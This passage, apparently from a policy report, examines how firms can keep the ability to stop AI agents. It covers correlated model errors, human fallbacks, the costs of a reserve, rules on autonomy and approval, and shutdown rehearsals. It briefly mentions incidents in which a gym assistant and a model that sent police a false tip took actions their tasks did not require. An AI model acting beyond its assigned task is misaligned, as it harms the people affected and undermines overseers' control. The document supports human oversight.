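Using several agents still helped. When Ron and colleagues had three programs vote on each answer, average failures fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested twelve models on 224 problems and found that voting among three programs gave only 43% of the improvement expected if their failures were independent. When one model wrote all the programs, the figure was below 30%.

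The most accurate models may also be the most likely to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong in one set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. A firm that picks the two most capable agents may therefore get less protection than it expects. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting suppliers can overstate how different their models are.

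Suppose there is a 50% chance that the second agent shares the first agent's fault. Switching away from a faulty first agent then prevents $2.5 million of harm on average instead of $5 million, so the threshold for switching doubles from 7% to 14%. If every capable model has the fault, switching prevents no harm, and the firm needs a fallback that does not use those models.

### Keep people who practise the work

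People who still do the work can correct an agent as well as take over from it. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cyber-security agency CISA and its partners, covers AI in the systems that run power plants, factories and other physical equipment. It advises operators to keep a way back to manual control or conventional automation, and to decide in advance how badly the AI must perform before they switch.

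Older software can be part of the fallback. *The AI Resilience Gap* gives the example of a firm that replaces fixed rules for monitoring transactions with an AI model. Scrapping the old rules may leave the firm with no other way to do the monitoring, whereas maintaining them lets it go back to a cruder system while it investigates the model.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do their tasks without AI. If a team worked without its agent one day in ten and produced half as much on those days, it would lose 5% of its output. This practice should include difficult cases, because an agent is most likely to leave those to people. The evidence that experts lose skills is mixed, but beginners who hand their work to AI seem to learn less, so they probably need this practice most.

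Budget cuts are the main threat to this measure. *The AI Resilience Gap* describes a firm that can cope without its customer-service assistant because it still has a staffed contact centre. Managers could shrink the centre until it is too small to take over from the assistant. Customers wouldn't notice when the cut was made, because the assistant would still be answering them.

### What is a reserve worth?

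Suppose the firm in the illustration, which produces output worth $1 million a month, spends $0.6 million a year, or 5% of its output, on keeping staff in practice and tools maintained. This reserve lets it recover in about three weeks instead of six months, which cuts the lost output from $1.8 million to $0.2 million. The removal cost, which also includes $0.2 million for switching, falls from $2 million to $0.4 million, and the threshold for stopping falls from 40% to 8%.

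Suppose the firm finds evidence that puts the chance of a serious fault at 20%. Without the reserve, it would keep the agent and face an average loss of $1 million (20% of $5 million). With the reserve, it would stop the agent at a cost of $0.4 million. The reserve saves $0.6 million per episode and covers its own cost if there is one such episode a year.

The result changes if other people bear some of the harm.

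| Share of harm the firm bears | Threshold without reserve | Threshold with reserve | Firm's saving per episode | Episodes a year needed to cover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 8% | $0.6m | 1 |
| 50% | 80% | 16% | $0.1m | 6 |
| 40% | 100% | 20% | None | The reserve never pays |

With three episodes a year, the reserve would save $1.8 million in total, three times its cost. But a firm that bore half the harm would save only $0.3 million, less than the reserve costs. Firms will therefore tend to keep too little fallback when others bear the harm, even if their managers calculate correctly.

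A reserve can also be too expensive. This one can save at most $1.6 million per episode, the difference between the two removal costs. If serious suspicions arise less often than about once every two years and eight months, the firm should look for a cheaper fallback. The firm could lower the reserve's net cost by having the reserve staff do useful work, such as checking samples of the agent's output.

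### Should rules limit autonomy or require approval?

Making firms pay for more of the harm would give them a better reason to keep a fallback. Regulators could also restrict agents directly, but researchers disagree about what to restrict.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, oppose building agents that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. They argue that the risk to people grows as users hand over control, and see no clear benefit in handing over all of it. They prefer semi-autonomous agents that people can reliably override. They cite, for example, a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems.

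Recent incidents support the concern about giving agents too much freedom. The gym assistant and the model that sent police a false tip could both take actions that their tasks did not require. The paper's claim that full autonomy has no clear benefit is harder to defend now that agents write most of the code at some companies, but most of those agents work within some limits, so the paper might not count them as fully autonomous. The effect of a ban would depend heavily on how it defined full autonomy. If any limit made an agent semi-autonomous, the ban would cover almost nothing, but if only tight limits counted, it could stop much of today's software engineering.

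Anthropic argues that making people approve every action adds friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and its later approval experiment supports this. The company would rather focus on whether people can monitor agents and intervene. But its evidence comes mostly from software, which it acknowledges is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it, whereas an insurance manager has no quick way to test whether an agent was right to refuse a claim.

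The ability to intervene is also a weak standard if it only means having an off switch. Passi and Singh point out that a pause button does not help someone who cannot tell what the agent has done. It does not help a firm that would lose $2 million by pressing it, either.

A rule could combine elements of both positions, since Mitchell and colleagues do not ask for approval of every action and Anthropic does not argue for agents without limits. Regulators could require human consent for irreversible, high-stakes actions and make firms show that they could cope with stopping their agents. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) similarly proposes that operators must not let dependencies build up that prevent a safe shutdown. If that happens, the operator would have to restore the ability to shut the agent down safely before it continues any work that affects safety.

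### Rehearse a shutdown

A rehearsal tests all three parts of oversight and gives an estimate of the removal cost. The argument for rehearsing is based largely on failures such as Knight Capital's, where staff had no adequate emergency procedure.

A firm should start with the agent whose loss would do most damage to an important service. Consider the insurance firm whose agent raised its capacity from 1,000 claims a week to 2,500, and suppose its output and potential harm match those in the illustration. Before the rehearsal, its managers should write down three things:

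1. The minimum service it must maintain, such as settling the 600 urgent claims that arrive each week.
2. The level of suspicion at which they would want to stop the agent, such as 20%.
3. The harm a serious fault could do, such as $5 million.

The second and third figures limit how much removal can cost. Stopping the agent at 20% suspicion is worthwhile only if removal costs $1 million or less.

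The firm then turns the agent off for five working days, including its busiest day, and gives most staff no notice. In a shorter test, people could wait for the agent to return. To test vendor dependence, staff can use the second supplier's agent during the first test. A few months later, the firm repeats the test without any AI agents to measure class dependence. A manager can restart the agent if customers are about to suffer serious harm, but the firm should then count the test as failed. If the agent defends a network or controls dangerous equipment, the firm should run the test on a copy of the system.

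| What to measure | What it tests | Failing result |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the agent's last action | Whether staff can find and stop scheduled tasks and any agents it has started | Something is still running after an hour |
| Time to finish or undo incomplete claims | Whether the records are good enough | Staff need the agent or the person who set it up |
| Urgent claims settled each day | Whether the fallback provides the minimum service | Fewer than 120 a day by the fifth day |
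| Planted errors caught in a sample of claims | Whether staff can still judge the work | Fewer than the managers' target |
| Lost and postponed work, overtime and switching costs | The removal cost | A projected total above $1 million |

The last measure needs a projection because five days cannot show how a firm would cope for months. The ten clerks may get through the week by postponing routine claims, so the firm should count those claims as lost output. If the clerks are as fast as before, the firm initially loses 60% of its output. Assuming output recovers at a steady rate and the switching cost is $0.2 million, the removal cost stays below $1 million only if the firm recovers fully within about 2.7 months. Managers should therefore ask staffing agencies how soon they could supply trained clerks, and how many other clients would want the same people in an emergency.

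If the firm passes with a rival agent but fails without AI, it can change suppliers but has no good response to a fault that all capable models share. The clearest sign that it cannot safely withdraw the agent is a backlog of urgent claims that is still growing on the fifth day. If 120 urgent claims arrive each day and the clerks settle 90, the number of people waiting for urgent help grows by 30 a day. Until the firm can pass, it should take the riskiest work away from the agent and accept only as many claims as its fallback can handle.
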